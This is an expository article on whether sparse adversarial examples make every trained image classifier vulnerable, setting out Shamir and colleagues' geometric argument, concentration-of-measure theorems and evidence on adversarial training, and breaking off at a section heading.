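# Do adversarial examples with few changed inputs show that every well-trained network is vulnerable? The geometric argument and the evidence on defences

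## The question and the terms it needs

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a neural network labels it wrongly, although a person would label it as before. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013, and a large literature on attacks and defences has followed. Most of it concerns imperceptible changes to every pixel of an image. A smaller part concerns sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels but may change those as much as the image format allows. Broken pixels on an LED screen and stickers on a road sign are physical examples of sparse changes.

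Researchers disagree about whether training can protect a network against attacks that change only a few inputs. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argued from geometry that changing roughly m input numbers should be enough to mislead a network that sorts inputs into m classes. They concluded that adversarial training, the standard defence, "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples". In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) reported large gains from that defence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, attacks limited to 20 pixels fooled an ordinary network on almost every test image, while one of the adversarially trained networks still classified 61.7% of the images correctly.

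Both can be correct, because Shamir and colleagues wrote about whether such inputs exist, while Zhong and Liu measured how often a particular set of attacks finds one by changing at most 20 pixels. How much the two conflict depends on a few definitions.

### Networks, scores and margins

A classifier takes a list of n numbers, the coordinates of the input, and returns one of m labels. For an image, the numbers are brightness values. A 28-by-28 greyscale picture has n = 784. A 32-by-32 colour picture has 1,024 pixels with three numbers each (red, green and blue), so n = 3,072. The network computes a score for each class, also called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score.

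A network computes its scores by passing the input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights. A very common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Because its graph is two straight lines joined at a bend, a network built from such units is piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The geometric argument of 2019 relies on this property.

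The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the network errs when the margin is negative. In one of Shamir and colleagues' runs on handwritten digits, a picture of a 7 scored 11.98 for the class 7 and at most 5.33 for any other class, a margin of 6.65. After their algorithm altered 11 pixels, the picture scored 4.52 for the class 7 and 18.69 for the class 3, a margin of −14.17.

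That run was a targeted attack, which must produce a wrong class chosen beforehand. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class. Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted one, so if no untargeted attack can cause an image to be misclassified within a given number of changes, no targeted attack can either. The distinction matters for comparing the two sides because the 2019 argument concerns targeted attacks, while the tests of defences mostly use untargeted ones.

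Each step of adversarial training begins with an attack that searches for the permitted change to a training image that most increases the network's error. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

### Counting changes

There are several ways to measure how far an altered input lies from the original, and they rank changes very differently. The Hamming distance, or L0, is the number of coordinates in which the two inputs differ, however large each difference is. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. Take the three-number input (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and two altered versions of it:

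| Altered input | Hamming (L0) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.25, 0.45, 0.95) | 3 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The change in the top row is smaller by Hamming distance (L0) but much larger by the other two measures. Results about one distance do not carry over to another, and Shamir and colleagues warn that their argument works only for L0.

Zhong and Liu count a pixel in a colour image as changed if any of its three numbers has changed, so a limit of 20 pixels allows changes to as many as 60 coordinates. The 2019 argument is stated in terms of changed coordinates, which should not be confused with changed pixels. The two counts are equal for greyscale digits but can differ by a factor of three on CIFAR-10.

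### Robust accuracy as a distribution

For each test image there is a smallest number of changes that makes the network err: its minimum count. An image that the network already gets wrong has a minimum count of zero. Robust accuracy at budget k is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that the attacks fail to break with k changes. With perfect attacks this would be a simple statement about minimum counts:

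robust accuracy at k = (number of test images whose minimum count exceeds k) ÷ (number of test images)

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity this way for any distance. A table of robust accuracies at several budgets then shows how the minimum counts are distributed. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a curve across budgets, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues gave similar advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). For attacks with no fixed budget, they considered the mean or median distance to an adversarial example the most useful single number.

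*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) contains the figures for a worked example. It follows one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network across budgets, using sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), a standard test that combines two attacks guided by the network's gradients with one random search and counts an image as broken if any of them breaks it. (A gradient records how fast the error changes as each input number changes.)

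| Budget in pixels | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

Subtracting neighbouring entries gives the distribution. About 27% of the images have an apparent minimum count of five or less, including those the network misclassified from the start. Another 14% need between 6 and 10 pixels, and just under 20% are still classified correctly with 30 pixels changed. The median is between 11 and 15 pixels. The 20-pixel figure comes from 2,000 images and the others from 1,000, so the differences are slightly imprecise. In the same tests, an ordinarily trained network had a robust accuracy of 20.6% at three pixels, so its median is three or lower.

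The word "apparent" is needed because an attack can overestimate a network's robustness but cannot underestimate it. If an attack succeeds on an image with 18 changes, the minimum count is at most 18. If it fails, a better attack might have succeeded. Scionis and colleagues point out that high robust accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the figure alone is not enough to determine which.

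A second network in the same 2026 tests shows how much this can matter. At 20 pixels, the two gradient-guided attacks, each used alone, left it correct on 84.0% and 80.5% of the images. The random search left 61.4% correct, and sAA as a whole left 61.3%. A new attack that draws its proposals from the gradient but keeps only those that lower the margin left 58.0%. If the network is still correct on 58% of the images after 20 changes, the median minimum count appears to exceed 20. A longer run of a variant of the new attack left 55.3%, and also counting the images that only sAA had broken lowers the figure to a little over 54%. The median is still above 20, but a further drop of about five points would bring it down to 20 or lower without any change in the network.

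### What "vulnerable" can mean

People who say that networks are vulnerable to sparse attacks may be making any of four claims:

- (a) Changing a few coordinates alters the answer, if the new values may be any numbers at all.
- (b) Changing a few coordinates alters the answer with values that the input format allows, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.
- (c) The number of changes needed is a small share of the input, and a person would still give the altered input its old label.
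- (d) An attacker can actually find such a change.

The gap between (a) and (b) can be very wide. Suppose an image has 100 coordinates, all at zero, and the margin starts at 2 and falls by 0.05 for each unit added to any coordinate. If values are unlimited, an attacker can make the margin negative by setting one coordinate to 41. If no coordinate may exceed 1, the attacker has to change 41 of them. Shamir and colleagues let all values range from minus to plus infinity and say that their analysis therefore does not apply directly to images. The tests of defences are stricter. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, for instance, an attack succeeds only if a fresh check confirms that the network errs, that at most k pixels differ and that every value lies between 0 and 1.

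Claim (c) needs a standard for what counts as a small change. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) observes that calling a change small requires choosing a distance function and a scale on it. Eleven pixels are 1.4% of a 784-pixel digit, and 20 pixels are 2% of a CIFAR-10 image. In the 224-by-224 photographs used for larger tests, 50 pixels are only 0.1%. The test here is whether the image keeps its true label, not whether the change is invisible, since a sparse attack may turn a grey pixel bright red, and Zhong and Liu acknowledge that such changes remain perceptible. If an attack erases a few dozen well-chosen pixels of a handwritten 7, the digit may become a 1, and a network that then answers "1" is correct.

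Claim (d) is about finding adversarial examples, which may be hard even when they exist. A CIFAR-10 image has more than 10^41 different sets of 20 pixels, even before counting the choices of new colours. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied whether changing at most k inputs can alter a model's answer when every input is either 0 or 1. A computer can answer this question efficiently for linear models and decision trees. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. This worst-case result does little to reassure a defender, because the attacks in sAA take at most 10,000 steps each and almost always succeed against ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The 2019 algorithm, by contrast, requires full knowledge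 of the network and infinitely precise numbers. Its inventors claim no practical advantage for it and intend it to explain why adversarial examples exist.

Each of the four claims also depends on which networks it covers. An experiment shows that attackers found adversarial examples in the particular trained networks tested. Several theoretical papers aim for much stronger results. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, provided the data come from a smooth generative model. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) argues that for certain classes of problems adversarial examples are unavoidable, including those that change only a few inputs. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) argues, by contrast, that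 the limit does not apply when the data of each class are concentrated in a small enough part of input space, and that robust classifiers then exist.

A single accurate network with a proof of robustness would refute the claim that every accurate network has adversarial examples, but no number of broken networks can establish it. A network that has only withstood the attacks tried so far does not refute it. The claim is limited to accurate networks because a network that gives every input the same label is useless but never changes its answer.

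### How large k must be

If a network uses more than one label, changing enough coordinates of an input can always change its label, however the network was trained. Copying in the values of a valid input from a different class, one coordinate at a time, turns the original into that input after at most n replacements, where n is the number of coordinates. A claim that adversarial examples "exist" therefore has little content without the number of changes required.

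The proposed answers differ widely. Shamir and colleagues describe a case in which all n coordinates must change, because one class region has every coordinate below 1 and another has every coordinate above 2. They regard this case as untypical and expect about m + 1 changes for networks in general. The guarantee from Shafahi and colleagues grows, up to a constant factor, with the square root of n, which is 28 for a 784-pixel digit and about 55 for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image.

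For ten classes, m + 1 is 11 coordinates, which occupy at least four colour pixels and at most 11. If most images withstand any valid change to 20 pixels, the prediction fails for that network under claim (b) but may still hold under claim (a).

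## The case for universal vulnerability from the geometry of networks

Shamir and colleagues tried to explain why an attacker can turn an input of any class into any other class by changing a few coordinates. If this is possible everywhere, every point of every class lies close to the boundaries with all the other classes, which they found "very counterintuitive and mysterious". Their explanation rests on the geometry of n-dimensional space under Hamming distance, and uses no facts about images and almost none about training. They develop it first for an arrangement of flat boundaries and then for deep networks, allowing inputs, weights and scores to be any real numbers in both cases.

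### Cells between hyperplanes

A hyperplane is the set of inputs at which a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, equals zero. This expression is positive on one side of the hyperplane and negative on the other. In this linear part of the argument, m is the number of hyperplanes, not the number of classes.

The weights form a matrix M with m rows and n columns, and the constants form a vector b. For an input x, the entries of Mx + b are the values of the m expressions, and their signs show which side of each hyperplane x lies on. All inputs with the same list of signs form a cell. Twenty hyperplanes can cut a space of twenty or more dimensions into 2^20 cells, slightly more than a million. A classifier labels the cells, so one class may consist of many cells scattered across the space.

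Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper gives a sufficient condition for an attacker to reach a given target cell from any starting point x by changing at most k coordinates. Each column of M belongs to one input coordinate and lists how fast the m expressions change as that coordinate rises. The condition is that some combination of at most k columns has the same signs, entry by entry, as the target cell.

The proof takes a few lines. Let d be the vector that holds the coefficients of the combination in the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, so that Md has the signs of the target cell. Move from x to x + c·d, where c is a positive number. The expressions become

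M(x + c·d) + b = (Mx + b) + c·Md

The first term on the right does not depend on c, while the second grows in proportion to it. Once c is large enough, the second term determines every sign, and the input is in the target cell.

Suppose there are three hyperplanes, the expressions at x are (4, −3, 5), and the target cell has the signs (−, +, +). Let the column of the first coordinate be (1, 4, 2) and that of the second (3, 1, 1). All entries are positive, so changing either coordinate alone pushes all three expressions in the same direction and cannot lower the first while raising the second. But the first column minus the second is (−2, 3, 1), which has the target signs. Raising the first coordinate by 3 and lowering the second by 3 changes the expressions by (−6, 9, 3), to (−2, 6, 8), which puts the input in the target cell. The third expression was already positive and did not need to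 change, but Theorem 1 still requires a push in the positive direction, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### How many columns an attacker needs

An orthant is the set of all vectors with a given list of signs. It generalises the quadrant of a plane, and m-dimensional space has 2^m orthants. An attacker needs k of the n columns to have a combination in the target's orthant, and the question is how small k can be. Shamir and colleagues study the case they regard as typical, in which the entries of M are random, independent and equally likely to be positive or negative.

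For k = 1, each column's signs match the target's with probability 1 in 2^m, so a suitable column is likely to exist once n exceeds 2^m. With 20 hyperplanes, that means about a million input coordinates, more than most images have.

Two columns, g and h, reach exactly 2m orthants, provided that no entry is zero and no two of the ratios g_i/h_i are equal. Suppose an attacker combines the columns with coefficients u and v. The i-th entry of the combination changes sign where u·g_i + v·h_i = 0, which is a line through the origin in the plane of all pairs (u, v). The m entries give m distinct lines, which cut the plane into 2m sectors. The signs are constant within a sector, and no two sectors share the same signs, so each sector corresponds to a different orthant. This result is Lemma 2 in the 2019 paper, where the proof sorts the ratios instead of drawing lines. In the example above, the two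 columns reach six of the eight sign patterns, all except (+, +, −) and (−, −, +).

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns. If no two pairs reached the same orthant, together they would reach n(n − 1)·m orthants, which exceeds 2^m once n passes about √(2^m/m). For 20 hyperplanes, this threshold is 229, compared with a million for a single column.

Shamir and colleagues could not prove this estimate, because different pairs reach some of the same orthants. For example, the pairs (g, h1) and (g, h2) both reach the two orthants that g reaches alone. They tested the estimate by computer. With m = 20 and n = 250, all pairs of columns in a random matrix together covered about 35% of the orthants, compared with about 70% if the pairs had been independent.

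The 70% is easy to reproduce. The 31,125 pairs reach 40 orthants each, which averages 1.19 hits per orthant, and independent hits at that rate would reach about 70% of the orthants. The overlap they name explains little of the drop to 35%, since leaving out the orthants reached by single columns lowers the estimate only to about 66%. Repeated hits on the orthants one sign away from a column's own probably matter more. For a column g, there are only 20 such orthants, and each of the 249 pairs that contain g reaches two of them.

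They report that coverage rises rapidly towards 100% as n grows beyond 250, and they call the formula an excellent approximation. At n = 250, however, two changes reach only about one in three target cells by this route, so their claim that making two changes "typically suffices" fits somewhat larger inputs better.

For larger k, the number of orthants that k columns in general position reach has an exact formula:

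2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, k−1)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This step is rigorous. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967), credit the result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli. They state it in the form needed here, as the number of sign patterns that a system of linear inequalities can satisfy.

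Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one item at a time. In the present setting it runs as follows. The k coefficients form a k-dimensional space, and each of the m entries contributes a hyperplane through its origin. Let R(m, k) be the number of regions into which these hyperplanes cut the space. A new hyperplane splits every region that it passes through into two. To count those regions, look at the new hyperplane itself, which has k − 1 dimensions and which the old ones cut into R(m, k − 1) pieces. Hence

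R(m + 1, k) = R(m, k) + R(m, k − 1)

and since a single hyperplane always makes two regions, repeated use of this rule produces the formula. It gives 2 orthants for one column, 2m for two, and 382 for three columns when m = 20.

When k = m, the formula gives 2^m, which is all of the cells. Any m columns in general position can therefore reach any target cell, without luck or a large n. This conclusion does not apply to the exceptional case in which every coordinate has to change, because that case uses 2n hyperplanes, which is more than the number of columns.

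For values of k below m, Shamir and colleagues approximate the count by m^(k−1) and assume that different choices of k columns cover orthants independently, an assumption that they call non-rigorous. They conclude that k changes should be enough whenever

n > 2^(m/k) / m^((k−1)/k)

Evaluating this formula shows how strongly the requirement depends on the number of hyperplanes:

| Coordinates changed (k) | n needed for 20 hyperplanes | n needed for 40 hyperplanes |
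|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 2 | 229 | about 166,000 |
| 3 | 14 | 882 |

The approximation drops constant factors. For example, it uses n³ for the number of ways to choose three columns, when there are only about n³/6, and correcting this would nearly double the two entries for k = 3. The correction matters little for an arrangement of 20 hyperplanes. But a deep network may contain thousands of units, each with its own boundary, so a bound that depends on the number of boundaries would be of little use.

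### Following the scores through a deep network

For deep networks, Shamir and colleagues replace the counting argument with an algorithm in which the number of changed inputs depends only on the number of scores. From here on, m is again the number of classes.

The algorithm starts from the attacked input x and any input y that the network assigns to the target class. x and y may differ in every coordinate. The algorithm aims to construct an input z that matches x outside a small set of coordinates but receives exactly the same m scores as y. The network must then give z the same label as y, whatever rule it uses to turn scores into labels. Depth, width, convolutional layers and max-pooling layers make no difference as long as the whole network is piecewise linear.

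The basic version has four steps:

1. Draw a straight line from x to y and compute the scores along it. The line crosses finitely many regions, so the scores follow a path made of finitely many straight segments, from the scores of x to those of y.
2. Choose any m coordinates of x and hold all the others fixed.
3. In the current region, an m-by-m matrix relates changes in these coordinates to changes in the m scores. Invert the matrix to find the changes that move the scores along the path.
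4. Make those changes until the input reaches a new region, the path bends or the scores arrive at their destination. Unless they have arrived, return to step 3 with the matrix that now applies.

Step 1 draws the line between the inputs x and y rather than between their score vectors, because the network may be unable to produce some combinations of scores. Every point on the path is the score vector of an input on the line from x to y.

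A case with two classes and two free coordinates shows what a single step involves. Suppose the local matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). Raising the first coordinate by one unit then adds 1 to the first score and 3 to the second, and raising the second coordinate by one unit adds 2 and 1. Suppose also that the path requires the first score to fall by 4 and the second to rise by 3. If a and b are the changes in the two coordinates, then

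a + 2b = −4
3a + b = 3

and the solution is a = +2 and b = −3. A pixel whose values must lie between 0 and 1 can neither rise by 2 nor fall by 3, so this step would be impossible in an image. Shamir and colleagues suggest that changing more coordinates would allow smaller changes to each, and they list the trade-off between the two among their open problems.

The input may also leave the region before the step is complete. Suppose it leaves a quarter of the way through, when the coordinates have changed by +0.5 and −0.75 and the scores by −1 and +0.75. Crossing the boundary switches one ReLU unit on or off, which changes the local matrix. If its second row is now (1, 1), the remaining score changes of −3 and +2.25 require coordinate changes of +7.5 and −5.25, bringing the total coordinate changes to +8 and −6.

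The argument depends on how one measures distance from x. In Hamming distance, the altered input is two changes away from x after both the first and second stretches, because each changed coordinate counts once, however many times the algorithm adjusts it. The network's output does not depend on the inputs in between. The L2 distance, however, grows from 0.9 after the first stretch to 10 after the second. Since a network can have a vast number of regions, the argument does not guarantee that the L2 distance stays small.

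Because y can come from any class, the result covers targeted attacks. It also needs no assumption about how much of the input space each class fills, unlike arguments that derive vulnerability from the distribution of the data.

### Where the algorithm can get stuck

The algorithm may need to invert a singular matrix, which has no inverse. If the rows in the example were (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second score would always change by twice as much as the first, and no choice of a and b could lower one and raise the other. Shamir and colleagues argue that a singular matrix is extremely unlikely. A random matrix of real numbers is singular with probability zero. A network with t ReLU units has at most 2^t linear maps, and there are finitely many ways to choose m columns from each, so the probability that any of these matrices is singular is still zero. This argument treats the weights as random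 draws, which trained weights are not.

A second way to get stuck is what they call reflection. In the example, the input reaches the boundary when its first coordinate has risen by 0.5. Suppose the unit that switches there had produced the first coordinate's entire effect on the second score, so that the second row becomes (0, 1). The remaining score changes now require b = +2.25 and a = −7.5. The first coordinate would therefore have to fall, but that takes the input back across the boundary, where the old matrix applies and the first coordinate has to rise, so the input cannot make progress on either side.

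One extra free coordinate cures this. Suppose a third coordinate adds 1 to the first score for each unit, has no effect on the second score and does not influence the unit at the boundary. With c as its change, the equations are

a + 2b + c = −3
b = 2.25

and they have infinitely many solutions, namely all those with b = 2.25 and a + c = −7.5. The attacker can choose a = +1 and c = −8.5 and carry on across the boundary.

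In general, m equations in m + 1 unknowns have a line of solutions. Unless that line is parallel to the boundary, part of it lies on the far side, and the improved algorithm moves toward a random point on that part. This is why the predicted number of changes is m + 1 rather than m.

Shamir and colleagues also show that the algorithm cannot run forever by following an infinitely long route through the input space. There are finitely many matrices, all assumed to be invertible, so the length of the route is at most a constant times the length of the path of scores, which is finite.

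They could not rule out a "sinkhole", an infinite series of ever shorter steps that closes in on a point short of the destination. For example, around a corner where several boundaries meet, the matrix of each region might send the input on to the next boundary, so that it circles the corner forever. A program can detect this by requiring every step to bring the scores closer to their destination by some minimum amount, and the random choices that the extra coordinate permits may then lead around the sinkhole. They also leave open whether a proof can exclude sinkholes, perhaps with a better choice of path. For deep networks, then, there is good reason to expect the figure of m + 1, but it has not been proved, even when input values are unlimited.

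### The test on handwritten digits

To test the algorithm in practice, Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28 greyscale images of digits. The network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and classified 95.72% of the test images correctly. They let the algorithm change the 11 pixels whose brightness varies most across the training images, since m + 1 is 11 for ten digits. They ran the randomised version 1,000 times, stopping runs that strayed from the path of scores or took more than 2,000 steps.

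Many runs failed. The successful ones turned a picture of a 7 into each of the nine other digits, always by changing the same 11 pixels. In the run that produced a 3, all ten scores of the altered picture agreed with those of the target to two decimal places. With only 10 pixels to change, the algorithm found no adversarial examples.

This fits the theory well, because ten pixels are enough to solve for ten scores but leave none to spare for escaping reflections. The computers also worked with rounded numbers, so the infinite precision the analysis assumes was not essential, at least for a network this small.

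Other methods may succeed with fewer pixels than this algorithm needs, so its failure at 10 pixels does not establish a minimum. The algorithm must reproduce ten scores exactly, which is harder than an attacker's task of making one wrong score exceed the right one. Even an attacker who wanted to copy the target's scores would need to match only the nine differences between them, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the label. The evidence also comes from one shallow network, and the algorithm could give pixels values that no image can contain.

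### Extending the argument to L2 distance

Shamir and colleagues asked whether another argument could explain adversarial examples that are close in L2 distance. Daniely and Schacham (2020) partly answered this question in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They credit the 2019 paper as their inspiration and call its conditions on the weights mild, but object that it does not limit how far each coordinate moves.

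Their theorem concerns ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has a single output, whose sign is the label. For a given input x of length ‖x‖, a change of length about ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors, flips the label in most such networks, and an attacker can find the change by following the gradient.

A linear function with random weights illustrates why. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input, so the function's output is close to zero compared with the length of the input times the steepness of the function. A short step along the gradient can therefore change the output's sign. The proof shows that the random network's gradient stays steep enough throughout a neighbourhood of x for a short step to change the sign of its output too.

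Daniely and Schacham also tested networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They scaled the images to length 28, the square root of 784, so that ‖x‖/√n equals 1. For most of the 1,000 images they attacked, they found an adversarial example a few units away.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that the layers get narrower. They proved that random networks of fixed depth, with a wide range of layer widths, are so nearly linear around a given input that a short step along the gradient flips the sign of the output. They also found that this result can fail when the depth grows as a suitable power of the number of input coordinates, because a random network can then compute an almost constant function, which rules out adversarial examples.

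Both theorems apply to networks before training. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Neither theorem rules out robust classifiers. Daniely and Schacham emphasise that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including tasks for which some robust classifier exists. Their result shows that most settings of the weights give a vulnerable network, so training could still find a robust one.

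### The conjecture about defences

The claim about adversarial training comes from a more general conjecture. Shamir and colleagues expect targeted adversarial examples at small Hamming distance whenever the map from inputs to scores is piecewise linear. The number of changed inputs they predict depends on the number of classes and nothing else about the network. Some defences put an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, in front of the classifier. This adds layers but doesn't change the number of classes or the piecewise linearity, so the conjecture also applies to the combined network.

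The argument also applies to adversarial training. Training changes the weights, and with them the boundaries and local matrices, but the algorithm can work with any invertible matrices. Shamir and colleagues accept that an adversarially trained network seems to resist the kind of change it was trained on, but they maintain that new adversarial examples exist for it. In the abstract of his MIT talk *A Simple Explanation for the Mysterious Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir went further. He claimed that the analysis shows many proposed "immunization techniques" are unlikely to succeed, and he promised others based on new geometric principles.

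Adversarial training could help a lot in practice even if the conjecture is true. In the worked step above, if training halves the effect of each coordinate on the scores while the required change in the scores stays the same, the solution goes from +2 and −3 to +4 and −6. The attacker still changes two coordinates, as the conjecture predicts, but must move each one twice as far. This is no obstacle when values are unlimited, but if pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker may have to spread the change over many more of them.

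Shamir later gave adversarial training a larger role in a different theory, which concerns L2 distance and two classes. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. Training first moves the boundary between the classes very close to this surface, then bends shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on its correct side. A short step off the surface is enough to cross the boundary, which would explain why adversarial examples are so close to the original images. In this model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so adversarial examples still exist but are further away. The model does not predict how many coordinates must change, so it cannot settle the 2019 conjecture.

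Shamir and colleagues name two defences that fall outside their conjecture and might work. One is to pass the image through a filter such as the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. They say such filters are usually discontinuous, which would break the path of scores into isolated pieces that the algorithm cannot follow from end to end. The median, however, is a continuous and piecewise linear function of its inputs. They add that earlier work had produced adversarial examples against these filters, but not at small Hamming distance.

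The other is to add random noise to the input. This shifts both x and its scores, so an attacker no longer knows exactly where the path begins. They caution that the noise may reduce the network's accuracy and must be unpredictable enough to stop an attacker from trying every possibility.

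## The case for universal vulnerability from the distribution of the data

A second argument for universal vulnerability starts from the data instead of the network. It applies to any classifier, including one that is not piecewise linear, but it requires the inputs to be spread out in a particular way. The argument relies on an effect called concentration of measure. If the coordinates of an input are independent, almost every input lies within a modest number of changes of any set that is not extremely improbable. The inputs that a classifier gets wrong form such a set, so almost every input is within a modest number of changes of an error.

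### Why a small set of errors is close to almost everything

The number of heads in 784 fair coin tosses can be anything from 0 to 784, but its standard deviation is only 14, so about 98% of all sequences have between 360 and 424 heads. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly those sequences with 359 heads or fewer, about 1% of the total. An attacker who starts from a sequence with 424 heads can cause an error by changing 65 heads to tails. Since 99% of sequences have 424 heads or fewer, 99% are within 65 changes of an error.

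The same thing happens for any error set whenever the coordinates are independent. Let p be the probability of the error set, and let D(x) be the smallest number of coordinates an attacker must change to move x into it. Changing one coordinate of x changes D(x) by at most 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies. If a is the mean of D(x), the probability that D(x) falls b or more below a is at most exp(−2b²/n), and the same limit applies above a.

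On the error set, D is zero, which is a full a below the mean. Hence p ≤ exp(−2a²/n), so the mean distance a is at most √(n ln(1/p)/2). Applying the inequality above the mean then shows that all but a share q of inputs lie within

k = √(n ln(1/p)/2) + √(n ln(1/q)/2)

changes of an error. With p and q both at 1%, k is about 3.03 times the square root of n:

| Input | Coordinates (n) | Changes (k) | Share of coordinates |
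|---|---|---|---|
| 28-by-28 greyscale digit | 784 | 85 | 10.8% |
| 32-by-32 colour image | 3,072 | 168 | 5.5% |
| 224-by-224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 1,180 | 0.8% |

Greater accuracy would raise these numbers very little. If the digit classifier erred once in a million inputs instead of once in a hundred, k would rise only from 85 to 116. The bound holds only when p is positive, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that never errs.

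### Three theorems and their assumptions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied inputs made of n bits, with all 2^n bit strings equally likely. They proved that for any classifier and any true labelling, if the error rate is p (at most one half), an attacker can raise it to 1 − q (at least one half) with the number of changes k given by the formula above. They also found the exact answer for this distribution, using an older theorem which shows that the hardest error sets to reach are those made up of all strings within some Hamming distance of a fixed string, as in the coin example. For large n, raising the error from 1% to 99% then takes at most 2.34√n changes, or about 65 for 784 bits, so the general formula overstates the number needed by roughly a third.

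In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) extended the result to every product distribution, in which the coordinates are independent but may have different distributions. They used an inequality due to Michel Talagrand, by which at most a share exp(−k²/n)/p of inputs lie more than k changes from a set with probability p. For p = q = 1%, this gives the same numbers as the table.

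A coordinate in this theorem can be a whole colour pixel. Its red, green and blue values may then depend on each other, and only different pixels must be independent. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so n = 1,024, and the bound is 97 pixels.

Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the argument applies to any event, not just the error set. If a network assigns a tenth of all inputs to some class, and the coordinates are independent, then 99% of inputs of length 784 are within 73 changes of an input in that class. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for product distributions, these attacks can be found in polynomial time, provided the initial error rate is not negligible.

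Shafahi and colleagues dropped the requirement of independence and let every coordinate take any value between 0 and 1. Their assumption is that no class is too densely packed. Let U be the highest probability density of a class relative to a uniform spread over the whole cube of possible images, so that U is at least 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of the cube. With probability at least

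1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n)

a random input from that class either already receives a wrong label or will receive one after at most k coordinate changes that keep all values between 0 and 1.

The proof applies Talagrand's inequality to the part of the cube that has other labels. This part fills at least half the cube, so all but a fraction 2·exp(−k²/n) of the volume lies within k changes of it. The remaining volume, where k changes cannot reach another label, holds at most 2U·exp(−k²/n) of the class's probability. Unlike the other two theorems, this one needs no initial errors, so it also covers a classifier that labels every natural image correctly.

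The result depends heavily on U. With 784 coordinates and U = 1, 65 changes are enough for 99% of inputs. But if each coordinate of a class uses only half its range, U is at least 2^784, and the guarantee requires about 656 changes. If each coordinate uses less than about 37% of its range, the theorem guarantees nothing, even for an attacker who may change all 784.

Packing a class into a small cube does not affect the theorem for product distributions in the same way. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* points out that concentration in Hamming distance does not depend on the scale of the data. Squeezing independent coordinates into a tenth of their range does not change how many coordinates differ between two points. If a classifier errs on 1% of such a class, almost all points in the class are still within 85 coordinate changes of an error,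 but a classifier that never errs on the class may be very robust.

### How this differs from the geometric argument

For ten classes, Shamir and colleagues predicted about 11 changed coordinates, whatever the size of the image. The concentration bound gives 85 for a digit and 168 for a CIFAR-10 image, and it grows with the size of the image rather than the number of classes. The two figures can still be close. For 224-by-224 photographs in 1,000 classes, their geometric argument gives 1,001 and the concentration bound gives about 1,180.

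In the concentration theorems, the altered input stays within the valid range, so they support a stronger claim than a result that allows inputs to take unlimited values. But they do not cover a share of the inputs, and in their basic form they guarantee only that the network makes some error, whereas the geometric algorithm tries to make it output a chosen class. The theorems are fully proved, so any doubt about them concerns their assumptions.

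Even where those assumptions hold, they leave a lot of room for defences. For random strings of 1,024 bits, one per pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, the exact result for the uniform distribution allows a classifier with 1% error to remain correct on about 86% of strings when an attacker may change 20 bits. That is well above the 61.7% that Zhong and Liu measured with 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. Random bits are not photographs, but the comparison shows that a limit of order √n would not by itself explain failures at 20 pixels.

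### Natural images do not have independent pixels

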